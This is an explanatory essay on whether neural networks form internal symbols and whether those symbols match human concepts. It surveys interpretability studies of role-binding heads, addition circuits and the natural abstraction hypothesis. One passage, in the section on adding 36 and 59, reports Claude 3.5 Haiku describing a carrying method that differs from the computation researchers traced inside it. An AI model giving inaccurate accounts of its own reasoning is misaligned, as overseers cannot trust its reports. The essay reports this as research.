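# Whether an AI's Internal Symbols Match Human Concepts

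## What it means for an AI's internal symbols to match human concepts

Most AI systems now learn from examples and a training procedure chosen by engineers. During training, the system develops its own way of encoding what it takes in as long lists of numbers. People sort the world with concepts, such as "cup" or "debt". Researchers in machine learning, philosophy and cognitive science have asked whether the system's encodings match these concepts, meaning that something inside the system plays the role that "cup" plays for a person. The answer matters to anyone who wants to ask a system why it did something, or to give it an instruction and have it act on the intended meaning.

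Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) wrote that there is "little reason to expect" the abstractions of a pure learning system to fit well with the ones humans use. An abstraction is a summary that keeps some distinctions and drops others, as a street map shows roads but not trees. The claim appears in a footnote to *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, a position paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022. It is a conjecture, since they ran no experiment and supported it only by a comparison with Wittgenstein's lion, which we could not understand even if it spoke. They also did not define "pure". The term surely covers a program that learns a game by playing against itself, but it is less clear whether it covers a language model, which learns from text that people wrote.

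### Symbols for talking and symbols for computing

Kambhampati and colleagues observe that people who want symbols in AI often want them for one of two unrelated reasons. Some want a lingua franca, a common language in which a person and a machine can exchange explanations and advice. Others think a machine needs symbols for its own reasoning. This distinction runs through the whole paper, and the footnote concerns the second kind of symbol. If a learning system does develop its own symbols, they will likely serve to make its computation more efficient, so there is no particular reason to expect them to make sense to a human reader.

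Most of the paper concerns a common language between people and AI. Its argument does not depend on whether AI needs internal symbols, which Kambhampati and colleagues consider an open question. Without shared symbols, they argue, people must either learn to read the machine's internal encodings, which they consider a poor way to design our future, or exchange raw data with it, such as highlighted patches of an image or recordings of a movement. Raw data may be enough for tasks that people perform by feel, but for long tasks with explicit rules it puts an intolerable load on the person. They suspect that the same load drove humans to evolve language.

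So they propose a symbolic interface. The machine still makes decisions with whatever internal model it has, but it also builds a second, rougher model in words the user already knows, which it uses to explain itself and take advice. In an earlier project by the same group, a user asks why the system chose one plan instead of another that the user had expected. The user has specified a list of concepts, and for each the system has a classifier, a small program that learned to detect the concept from positive and negative examples. The system searches for a missing precondition or a hidden cost, expressible in those concepts, that would account for its choice. It attaches a degree of uncertainty to the explanation because the classifiers make mistakes and the samples may be too few.

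Such an interface is difficult to build. Its vocabulary has to come from people, since symbols that a program invents may mean nothing to them. Existing object detectors supply much of the vocabulary for everyday scenes, but in a specialised field someone has to gather the words from users, developers or documents. Each word then has to be grounded, or linked to the things or inputs it stands for. The system should try to apply the word as the particular user would, and Kambhampati and colleagues expect the result to be "noisy at best".

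The remaining problem is that the vocabulary will have gaps, which the system has to notice, and this can be very hard. If it interprets a human demonstration using only the words it has, it may choose an interpretation that fits the demonstration but is wrong, with no sign that a word was missing. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the system should always keep some uncertainty about its interpretations. With a superhuman system, humans could be the ones missing a word, and the system would have to teach it to us.

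### Representations, concepts and symbols

A robot that unloads a dishwasher might photograph each item and use a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, to sort the items onto shelves. For each photograph, every unit produces a number called its activation. The activations of a group of units form a list of numbers, called a vector.

A representation is a pattern of activity inside a system that carries information about something and can affect what the system does. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria from Harding, who requires that the activations carry information about a property and that the system use this information in performing its task. An engineer might be able to work out from the robot's activations whether it took the photograph in the morning, because the light differs. But if the robot shelves everything the same way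 regardless, it isn't using that information, so the second requirement isn't met. By contrast, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that Templeton and colleagues found a component of a network's activations that encoded the Golden Gate Bridge and affected the network's behavior: when they strengthened it, the network fixated on the bridge. Usage varies between fields, and *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of the term across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, advises computer scientists to specify which notion of representation they mean.

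A concept is a way of grouping things that its user applies to new cases and draws inferences from. Someone with the concept "cup" can recognize the cups in a shop they have never visited, and knows that a cup can hold coffee. No single mathematical model of concepts is generally accepted, and *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2026) sorts the existing approaches into four families. People who study the insides of neural networks use the word more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description. Under either definition, a machine could have a concept that no language has a word for.

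"Symbol" is the most contested of these terms. The AI pioneers Newell and Simon took symbols to be physical patterns that could designate any expression. Critics complained that if everything that denotes something is a symbol, the term is too broad to be useful. It helps to define an internal symbol more strictly, as a reusable representation that stands for a category, role or variable and enters the same operations whatever fills it. The robot has symbols in this sense if it runs one rule, "put X with the other Xs", and can fill X with cups, plates or a kind of dish it learned about yesterday. It does not have them if it uses a separate, unrelated reflex for each kind of dish.

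Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, prefer an older idea from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a symbol is an entity that means something to someone. Its meaning depends on agreement, as a flag stands for a country by convention and not because of its cloth or ink. They allow that an interpreter can reach such an agreement internally, so a machine could in principle be its own interpreter. But they would judge whether it uses symbols by whether it adopts conventions, invents new ones and revises old ones. On their view, finding a distinct internal token would not settle the question.

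### Three grades of match

An internal symbol matches a human concept when it covers the same cases, plays the same part in inference and extends to new cases in the same way. A symbol can meet some of these conditions and not others, and a good score on coverage is the easiest to mistake for a full match. Many authors call this kind of match "alignment", a word also used for the separate problem of getting an AI's goals right.

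Suppose the household owns 24 cups with handles and 16 bowls without. After training, the robot has an internal symbol, K, that switches on for every cup and stays off for every bowl. The robot even uses K much as a person uses "cup", putting K items beside the kettle and fetching one when somebody wants coffee. Then the owner buys four Japanese tea cups without handles and two soup bowls with them. K stays off for the tea cups and switches on for the soup bowls, so it is wrong about all six. K had tracked handles all along, but the original 40 objects could not reveal this because "cup" and "thing with a handle" picked out exactly the same ones.

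A symbol can also apply to the right things but fail to play the right part in inference. Another robot might have a symbol that activates for all cups, including tea cups, but use it only to choose a dishwasher rack. When someone asks this robot for something to drink from, the symbol has no effect. The philosopher Marconi made a similar distinction in people between referential competence (applying words to things) and inferential competence (connecting words with one another). *Avoiding Conflict* (Kabbach and Herbelot, 2021) cites evidence that some brain pathologies affect one of these and leave the other intact.

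Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give a match a precise mathematical form. They picture a person at a set of knobs, each of which controls one property of a scene, with a display of the machine's internal variables alongside. If turning the knobs shows the person which variable goes with which property, the property's name can pass to the variable. In the simplest case, where each property can change without disturbing the others, a machine variable M must have the form M = μ(G, N), where G is a single property that the person understands, N is random noise and μ is the function that turns them into M. Two conditions apply:

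- While G stays fixed, M must not change, whatever happens to the other properties.
- As G increases, M must on average always rise or always fall.

The second condition rules out scrambled codes. A variable with the value 0.9 for a 6 cm wide cup, 0.1 for a 7 cm cup and 0.6 for an 8 cm cup would encode the width, but nobody could predict from those values what the variable would be for a 9 cm cup.

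This requirement is much stricter than agreement with human labels. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that learns the shape and size of a white figure from complete human labels. A second program that sees only the "shape" and "size" variables can predict better than chance which corner the figure is near, so information about position has leaked into those variables. Their definition excludes such leaks, and K would fail it as a symbol for "cup" once somebody turned the handle knob. The definition covers only how the scene sets the variable, not what the machine then does with it, which is the inferential part of a match.

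In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that even where a human and a machine concept seem to coincide, careful inspection would find differences. For example, researchers found a single unit in a network whose activation tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the unit's concept only overlaps with ours.

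### Whose concept?

There isn't quite one human concept of a cup to compare an AI's symbols with. Languages divide up household containers differently, and the divisions are hard to learn. *Native-likeness in second language lexical categorization* reports that, in a set of 60 common containers, no single feature separates what English speakers call bottles from the rest; shape, material and function all play a part. Native speakers keep adjusting such boundaries until at least age 14. Adults who share a language also differ. When the linguist William Labov varied the width, depth, contents and handles of drawn vessels, people disagreed about where cups stopped and bowls or mugs began, and they disagreed most about the odd-looking vessels.

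Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how much people's concepts vary. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half about animals and half about politicians. Each person got one target, such as "finch", and 36 pairs of other animals or politicians, and judged which of each pair was more like the target. Each pair was shown twice, and people gave the same answer the second time in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing. A statistical model that allowed for the remaining inconsistency then sorted people into groups with similar answers. Two people chosen at random shared a concept of an animal between 14% and 70% of the time, depending on the animal, and a concept of a politician between 13% and 33% of the time. Over most of the range, participants expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, whatever the true share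 was.

The study mostly measures how a concept connects to other concepts and reveals little about which cases it covers. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale will still point to the same penguins. Even so, the study weakens the case for any test that compares a machine's symbol with one person's concept, or with an average that may match nobody's. It would be fairer to test whether the symbol differs from people's concepts by more than those concepts differ from each other.

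### Two separate questions

Answering whether capable systems need internal symbols, for efficiency or to cope with larger problems, does not settle whether any symbols they form correspond to human concepts, or vice versa.

A robot could run entirely on symbols that don't match human concepts. One of its tokens might stand for anything that drips when tilted past 30 degrees, because drips slow it down. If that token fit into every rule that the token for plates fits into, it would be a symbol in the strict sense, even though no person has the concept.

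A robot could also hold our concepts without symbols. It might treat exactly the same things as cups as its owner does, including tea cups, and draw the same conclusions about them, even if its knowledge of cups were spread across thousands of graded connections that no general rule ever handled as a unit. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* describes one picture of neural networks in which a concept can be present without a slot of its own, because a network's vector is the sum of one vector for each concept it captures. A photograph of a red cup would produce something like e(red) + e(cup), where e(cup) is the vector that encodes "cup". Whether e(cup) is also a symbol depends on whether the operations that act on it would work equally well on e(plate) in its place.

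Kambhampati and colleagues wonder how long an AI's symbolic interface will stay separate from its internal reasoning in practice. Philosophers have long argued that language, which people developed to communicate, came to shape how they think. A machine that maintains a symbolic interface for its users might likewise come to reason in the interface's terms, though Kambhampati and colleagues add that its greater capacity may free it from the limits that words place on people.

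## Whether capable systems need internal symbols at all

Kambhampati and colleagues left open whether an AI needs symbols for its own reasoning. Researchers have argued about this for half a century, at first mostly by comparing what people and programs could do. More recently, they have looked inside trained neural networks and found mechanisms that treat a word as the filler of a role, whatever the word is. Networks seem to develop these mechanisms when they are trained on too many different cases to learn each one separately. This is far from proof that every capable system must have them.

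### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system is a machine that holds physical patterns, called symbols, and combines them into expressions, which it can create, change, copy and destroy. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the machine affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it. Some expressions designate processes, which the machine can carry out, much as a computer runs a program from its memory.

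They used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough system of this kind could be organised to show general intelligence, and "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence would turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. This section concerns the claim of necessity, which would be false if even one machine matched the range of human action without containing a physical symbol system.

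Newell and Simon offered this hypothesis as a generalisation from evidence, which "could indeed be false", and compared it to the germ theory of disease. Their evidence included twenty years of programs that played chess, solved puzzles and interpreted scenes by manipulating symbols. They also cited simulations of people solving problems, and the lack of any rival theory specific enough to build. That last point was fair in 1975 but is weaker now, because engineers build very capable systems by training neural networks, without writing any symbols into them. A defender of the hypothesis has to show that such networks contain symbols anyway. Newell and Simon also said that their notion of a symbol was not restricted to the symbols humans use, so even if the hypothesis is true, a machine's symbols might not match our concepts.

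### Systematic thought

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) bases its argument for symbols on the fact that people who can understand a sentence like "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". We would expect this if the mind builds both thoughts by putting the same three parts in different slots. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the neural networks of their day, which linked units by strength of association, gave no reason to expect it.

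Fodor and Pylyshyn considered how a network might do without slots for agent and patient. It could represent John's love for Mary as a set of features: John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient. This fails for the longer thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, because its six features also fit the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. The set doesn't record who is loved and who is hated. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would fix this, but the network would then need about as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite George Miller's estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

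They also argued from inference. If John went to the store and Mary went to the store, it follows that Mary went to the store. A symbolic machine can draw this conclusion with a rule that detaches either half of a sentence joined by "and". The rule does not depend on what the halves mean, so it works for sentences the machine has never processed before. They argued that a network that learned the same inference by association would depend on how often the whole and the part had occurred together in its training.

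Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that a network could have structured symbols, since an engineer could wire one up to imitate an ordinary computer. But then the symbols would explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for anyone who hopes networks offer a different theory of the mind. Either networks fail to explain why thought is systematic, or they explain it by implementing a language of thought and so aren't an alternative to one. This dilemma matters less for the narrower question of whether capable systems need symbols, because a network that built a symbol system for itself would have symbols whichever theory is right.

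### What a rule saves

Both arguments rely on economy, and a small example shows how much storage a rule can save. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and must complete sequences of the form ABA, such as "moon fish moon", from the first two tokens. A system that stored every answer separately would need a table with an entry for each ordered pair of different tokens, or 10,000 × 9,999 = 99,990,000 entries. A system with two roles, A and B, needs only the rule "repeat whatever filled A". Adding one token to the vocabulary would add 20,000 entries to the table but leave the rule unchanged.

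Planning gives an even steeper saving. An agent that can take any of ten actions at each step has 10^20 possible paths through a 20-step task. At a billion paths per second, checking them all would take more than 3,000 years. Suppose the agent has ten routines instead, each five steps long. Four routines fill the 20 steps, so there are only 10^4 combinations to check. (Some researchers derive an agent's symbols from routines of this kind.)

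The smaller search depends on having the right routines, though. There are 100,000 possible five-step sequences, and the agent has kept ten of them. If the solution needs one of the others, the agent can check all 10,000 combinations and find nothing. A person or a learning process has to choose the ten, and that may be the hardest part of the problem.

Newell and Simon based their account of problem solving on the limits of real machines and people, which can't explore an exponentially growing tree of options all at once. In chess, it's easy to check whether a position is checkmate, but they knew of no procedure that directly produces winning moves, so a player has to choose which few lines to examine.

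These numbers are strong evidence that a capable system must reuse what it learns, but weaker evidence about the form the reuse takes. A routine shortens a search whether or not anything in the agent represents it, and a network might handle all 99,990,000 pairs with a smooth calculation that doesn't cleanly separate a role from its filler. We have to look inside trained networks to find out what they do.

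### Variables inside a language model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Llama3-70B, an openly available language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They gave it two complete examples of a rule and an unfinished third, such as "cup tree cup, lamp dog lamp, moon fish". The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "moon"; under the other rule, ABB, it would be "fish". They chose the words at random and never repeated one between examples, so knowing which words usually go together would not help. The model answered correctly 95% of the time.

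Llama3-70B is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It keeps a vector for each position in the text and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Components called attention heads move information between positions. A head works out separately where to look and what to bring back, so it can find a word and return with something other than the word. Yang and colleagues describe three steps:

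1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads work on the last word of each example. At the second "cup", such a head looks back to the matching word. It brings back that word's place in the example and mostly leaves its identity behind. A match in first place marks "cup" as an A, and a match in second place would mark it as a B.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt. They look back at the last item of each finished example, where the marks are A and A, and predict that an A comes next.
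3. In the later layers, retrieval heads look for the word that fills role A in the unfinished example, and fetch "moon".

Programmers call the last step dereferencing: a program follows a pointer to a place in memory and reads the value there.

To identify the heads, Yang and colleagues transplanted activations from one prompt into another. For example, the prompt above can be paired with one that follows ABB: "tree cup cup, dog lamp lamp, fish moon". The correct answer to both prompts is "moon", and each finished example ends in the same word in both, but that word is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. They ran the second prompt, saved the output of one head, and pasted it into the model's run on the first prompt. A head that carries only words should change nothing, since the words are the same. A head that carries roles should make the model complete "moon fish" by the ABB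 rule and answer "fish", which is wrong for both prompts.

They scored each head by how far it moved the model's preference. As an invented example, suppose the model normally gives "moon" a 9 and "fish" a 4, so "fish" trails by 5. After the transplant, "moon" gets 5 and "fish" gets 8, so "fish" leads by 3. The head's score is 3 − (−5) = 8. To find the retrieval heads, they used a different pair of prompts that followed the same rule but ended in "moon fish" and "fish moon". With this pair, a head that carries the word itself should change the answer.

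High scores appeared in a fairly small number of heads, in the expected layers and positions, and these heads attended where the account predicted. When Yang and colleagues disabled the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable nearly all of the model's heads to get the same effect.

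Earlier research had identified ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it, and heads that produce "function vectors", which are compact encodings of a task. The symbolic induction heads were a different set from the ordinary induction heads, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the two scores. Their correlation with the function vector heads was 0.82.

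The variables are not fully abstract. When Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads across prompts, the outputs clustered mainly by role but kept some information about the particular word. They suggest this might explain why subject matter affects how well language models reason, as it does with people.

Yang and colleagues read their results as partial support for Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the network came to reason abstractly by developing symbol processing of its own. They also read them as evidence against researchers who thought such machinery had to be innate. Both readings seem reasonable for this task. However, Yang and colleagues use the word "necessary" because Llama3-70B fails without these heads. Disabling parts of one model cannot establish what Newell and Simon meant by the word, which was that no generally intelligent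 system could do without symbols.

### Why networks develop them

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, address more directly whether networks need symbols. They trained small networks from scratch under different conditions to see when symbols appeared. Each prompt had one complete example and the first two words of a second, as in "cup tree cup moon fish". In the basic task, the examples followed either an ABA or an ABB pattern. Most of the networks were transformers the size of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with about 90 million parameters.

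Their main test swaps one role for another. They averaged the network's activations at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same words. The difference between the two averages should contain the role and nothing about any particular word. They then took ABA prompts with new words, subtracted the ABA average at the third word and added the ABB average. The flip rate is the share of these prompts on which the network then gave the answer that ABB would require. A high rate means the network encodes the role separately from the word that fills it and uses the role to determine its answer, which comes close to the strict definition of an internal symbol.

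The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

| What Li and Webb varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50: 0%; 100: 5% | 500 and above: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

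In the last row, every token appears only as an A or only as a B in training, so the network can solve the task with two lists of words. The third word shows which rule applies, and the network picks the word from the matching list. Networks trained this way scored near the maximum on ordinary prompts, as did those with flip rates of 98%, so accuracy alone did not distinguish the two groups. Li and Webb then reversed the lists, so that the old A words appeared as Bs. With a vocabulary of 100, networks trained on fully tied words failed. With larger vocabularies they passed, even though word lists would have been enough in training.

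The effect of vocabulary is more likely due to a shortage of data than of storage. A network with 90 million parameters probably has room for a table of the 9,900 ordered pairs that 100 tokens allow, and for much bigger tables too. The vocabulary experiment used 2 million training prompts. With 100 tokens, each pair could appear about 200 times as the pair to complete. With 10,000 tokens, the prompts could cover at most one pair in fifty, and a network that learned each pair separately would not have learned the rest, however much storage it had. So the economy argument may apply to examples even more than to memory.

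Networks with small vocabularies can do the task without symbols. With 100 tokens, they answered new prompts correctly and had a flip rate of 5%, using a solution that Li and Webb describe as based on simple word statistics. But Li and Webb took these measurements when a network first reached 95% accuracy. When they trained well past that point, the flip rate rose sharply, as if the network had replaced one working solution with another.

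The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that look useful for symbols, such as the separation between which positions an attention head reads from and what information it copies from them, and flip rates stayed at 90% or above. They also trained a multilayer perceptron, one of the oldest and simplest kinds of neural network, which has no attention heads. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach full accuracy. How the perceptron implements the roles is still unknown.

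A similar pattern appeared in a task that involves matching attributes to people. For "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the answer is "tall". The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five and close to 100% with larger vocabularies. Tying words to roles lowered the rate only to 44%.

Like Llama3-70B, the small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, which work out the rule, but they applied the rule differently. The two words of the unfinished example can be thought of as occupying separate compartments of the same vector, one for A and one for B. The network always reads its answer from the same compartment. Under one rule, the later layers rotate the vector to move the other word there, and under the other rule they leave the vector unchanged. Two networks can evidently use the same roles and still differ in most of their mechanisms. Li and Webb suspect that a network would need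 more varied rules to develop symbolic induction and retrieval heads, but they have not tested this.

### Symbols as a description of the problem

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) doubt that symbols explain how minds or neural networks work. They rely on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the process by which it solves it. For example, a physicist would use an equation to describe the problem a dog solves when it catches a ball, but the dog's brain need not contain that equation. Griffiths and colleagues propose that logic and grammar similarly describe the problems that thinkers have to solve, and that neural networks, including brains, approximate the solutions by other means.

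Griffiths and colleagues argue that the old evidence for symbols no longer distinguishes systems that have them from systems that don't. Scientists used to infer symbols from three abilities: combining familiar parts in new ways, producing endlessly many new sentences, and learning from a few examples. Neural networks now show all three to some degree. In one study that Griffiths and colleagues cite, about 67% of the sentences that the language model GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. People are also less systematic than the symbolic theory requires. They take shortcuts, and they misjudge whether an argument is valid when they already have a view about its conclusion.

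Griffiths and colleagues admit that gaps remain. A change in capitalisation or a misspelling can alter a language model's behavior in seemingly piecemeal ways. The models also learn from trillions of words, whereas a person needs between 10 million and 100 million. Networks have shown these human-like abilities only after training on material that symbolic systems produced, such as language, mathematics and computer code. This is also true of Li and Webb's networks, since a symbolic rule generated every prompt they received.

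A defender of symbols can reply that Yang and colleagues supplied the kind of evidence Griffiths and colleagues ask for, because they examined the process rather than the behavior. Griffiths and colleagues cite that work and accept that one can interpret the process it describes as a form of symbol processing. The two camps also overlap, since Taylor Webb is an author of all three papers. Griffiths and colleagues expect networks to fall somewhere between simply implementing symbol systems and having nothing like them.

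Researchers still dispute how closely a network must approximate symbols before it counts as having them. In Llama3-70B the roles carry traces of the words that fill them, which favors Griffiths and colleagues. In Li and Webb's best networks the swap worked on all of about 400 new prompts, and a variable that reliable is hard to distinguish from an exact one. But the task was easy, because the network only had to record which of two rules applied. Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about thoughts inside thoughts, as when somebody doubts that John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally, and an ABA sequence has no such nesting. Newell and Simon had further requirements, including processes that can build any expression and modify it in any way, which neither experiment tested.

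### Whether richer models need fewer symbols

In *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, Sun (2026) expects explicit symbolic reasoning to matter less as AI improves. Sun argues from a "Compression Principle", under which every computational model simplifies reality and explicit symbolic reasoning makes up for what the model leaves out. A system with a richer model of the world should therefore need less of this reasoning.

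Sun gives the example of a busy intersection. A human driver cannot track the speed and path of every car and pedestrian, so a traffic light reduces the scene to three colors, and the driver reasons from the color. Self-driving cars that share their observations and predict one another's movements could work out directly whether it is safe to go. They would no longer need the light, but pedestrians still would. Sun concludes that symbols became central to AI because computers were weak, and that they will increasingly serve as an interface between machines and people. This interface is close to the common language that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed, but Sun also claims that machines will have less and less use for symbols of their own.

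Sun offers no experiment, and chess is an awkward case for the principle. A chess program represents everything on the board that matters to the game, but it still has to search through possible moves, and its limit is the time this takes. Similarly, the agent with 10^20 paths could use a perfect model to predict where any path leads, but it would still have to decide which ones to examine. Sun grants that rich models will still need inference and planning, and that systems will use symbols wherever these give a computational advantage. These concessions make the principle compatible with almost any finding about what networks contain.

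Li and Webb's results even suggest the opposite, because more varied training data produced more symbol-like mechanisms. Sun could fairly answer that a role hidden in a network's activations is not explicit symbolic reasoning, but this limits the argument to symbols that engineers write down and leaves open whether a network will develop its own.

*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a 2026 essay, defends the view of connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks. They hold that people are good at spotting patterns and poor at logic. In their view, we write symbols on paper to break a hard inference into visible steps, and with practice we learn to approximate this process in our heads. The essay notes that adults who learn something new may follow the systematic pattern only 70% to 90% of the time, and that professional mathematicians publish mistaken proofs.

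It draws the same lesson from AI. In 2024 a DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems by working in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A year later a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold-medal standard. Since then a general-purpose language model has found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years.

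These results are good evidence that an AI can be a strong mathematician without engineers building a formal symbol system into it. The comparison between 2024 and 2025 is rough, since language models improved in other ways during that year. We also can't infer much about a model's internal processing from its success in ordinary language. Yang and colleagues found something like variables inside Llama3-70B, which is also a general-purpose language model.

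### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because most people know how schools teach it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Researchers traced two parallel paths, one that roughly estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate were between 88 and 97, for instance, and the last digit were 5, only 95 would fit.

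When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The paths they traced inside the model do not look like that method. Their tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so it could have missed something. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do the sums by itself.

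Other researchers have also found that models split addition into approximate and exact parts. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that some components approximate the size of the answer while others determine exact properties, such as whether it is odd or even. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and proposed that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm. On a dial marked 0 to 9, for example, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Turning the hand from 0 by six tenths of a circle and then by nine tenths makes one and a half turns, which leaves it at 5, the last digit of their sum, 95.

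This is evidence against the view that a capable system must reason with the symbols people use, but it is weaker evidence against internal symbols in general. The exact path uses only the final digits, so it gives the same last digit for 36 + 59 as for 16 + 29 or 76 + 89. The category "ends in 6" enters the same operation whatever comes before the 6, so it might well qualify as a symbol. A critic can fairly object that a position on a dial is a graded quantity, and that turning a dial is not much like putting a token in a slot.

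Networks also vary in how much they reuse the same components for different tasks. The interpretability company Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting the result to February. The economy argument predicts this sort of reuse. But *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), which reports separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, found that addition and subtraction use mostly different neurons. Among the 100 most important neurons for each digit, the overlap between the two operations was 19% for units, 9.2% for tens and 19.8% for hundreds.

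Some networks do learn to carry. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examined 29 accurate small models trained on arithmetic. In a sum like 555555555 + 444444448, a carry from the last column has to pass through every other column. All 29 models handled carries with the same overall algorithm, although they implemented it differently. Nobody could tell from correct sums alone whether a network carries or combines an estimate with a last digit.

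### Roles that the experimenters chose

Even the clearest of these findings provides little evidence about whether an AI's concepts match ours. Li and Webb wrote the ABA and ABB rules, so they knew in advance that a good solution would distinguish two roles. They could then build two sets of prompts that differed only in the role and look for the difference inside the network. Yang and colleagues did much the same with Llama3-70B. The method works well for confirming a variable the experimenter already has in mind, but someone who doesn't know what to look for can't build the prompts.

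Subtracting one average from another can also hide other variables. Suppose one of Li and Webb's networks had sorted its vocabulary into frequent and rare tokens, and processed the two groups slightly differently. Each average covers 1,000 prompts and both use the same words, so the subtraction would cancel out this grouping. The experimenter could see a flip rate of 100% and never learn that the grouping existed.

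The roles are also unlike most human concepts. Anything can fill role A, so it has no borderline cases, and a Japanese tea cup fits as well as anything else. A concept such as "cup" or "debt" includes some things and excludes others, and the conclusions people draw from it depend on what it includes. A network could use roles A and B without error and still sort the contents of a kitchen by their handles, as the dishwasher robot did.

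## The case that internal concepts will match human ones

The main argument for expecting a network's concepts to roughly match human ones is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. On this view, our concepts come mostly from the world. If cups and trees are real patterns in the environment, any capable system that learns about the same environment should find them, whatever it is made of.

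Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divided the hypothesis into three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of minds and machines learn and use approximately the same summaries.

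The first two claims are about the world and need experiments, while Wentworth hopes to prove much of the third. Machines' concepts will match people's only if all three claims are true. If the world had good summaries but people used others, machines might develop the same concepts as each other but not the same ones as us.

### Why the world might supply the concepts

"Far away" can mean distant in space, later in time or in another part of a machine. Wentworth expects a small summary to be enough because chaos destroys most of the other information. When balls bounce around a box without losing energy, the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. But the slightest uncertainty about where the balls started grows until nobody can predict where any of them is. Someone predicting the state of the box an hour from now can therefore use little besides those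 three numbers. Similarly, the atoms in a gear move in countless ways, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on the gear's angle.

Wentworth also argues from the success of science. An early scientist who wanted to know how fast a sled goes down a hill might have considered the weather, the phase of the moon and any curses on the sled. In practice, controlling about a dozen variables is enough to get the same speed every time.

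A follow-up to the 2021 essay tested abstractability on a simulated network of randomly connected variables. The information shared between two distant regions, each containing 110 variables, had only about three to ten dimensions. This supports the first claim, at least for a simple kind of network, but it can't support the second, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

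Another argument comes from how easily people learn words. A one-megabyte picture contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible pictures, and a category could include or exclude any of them. To teach somebody an arbitrary category, you would have to label every picture, yet babies need only a handful of examples to learn a word. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, conclude that babies must do nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people share a small set of candidate meanings, but weaker evidence that those meanings come from the world, since babies also have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them. For machines, Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that different neural networks converge on similar representations.

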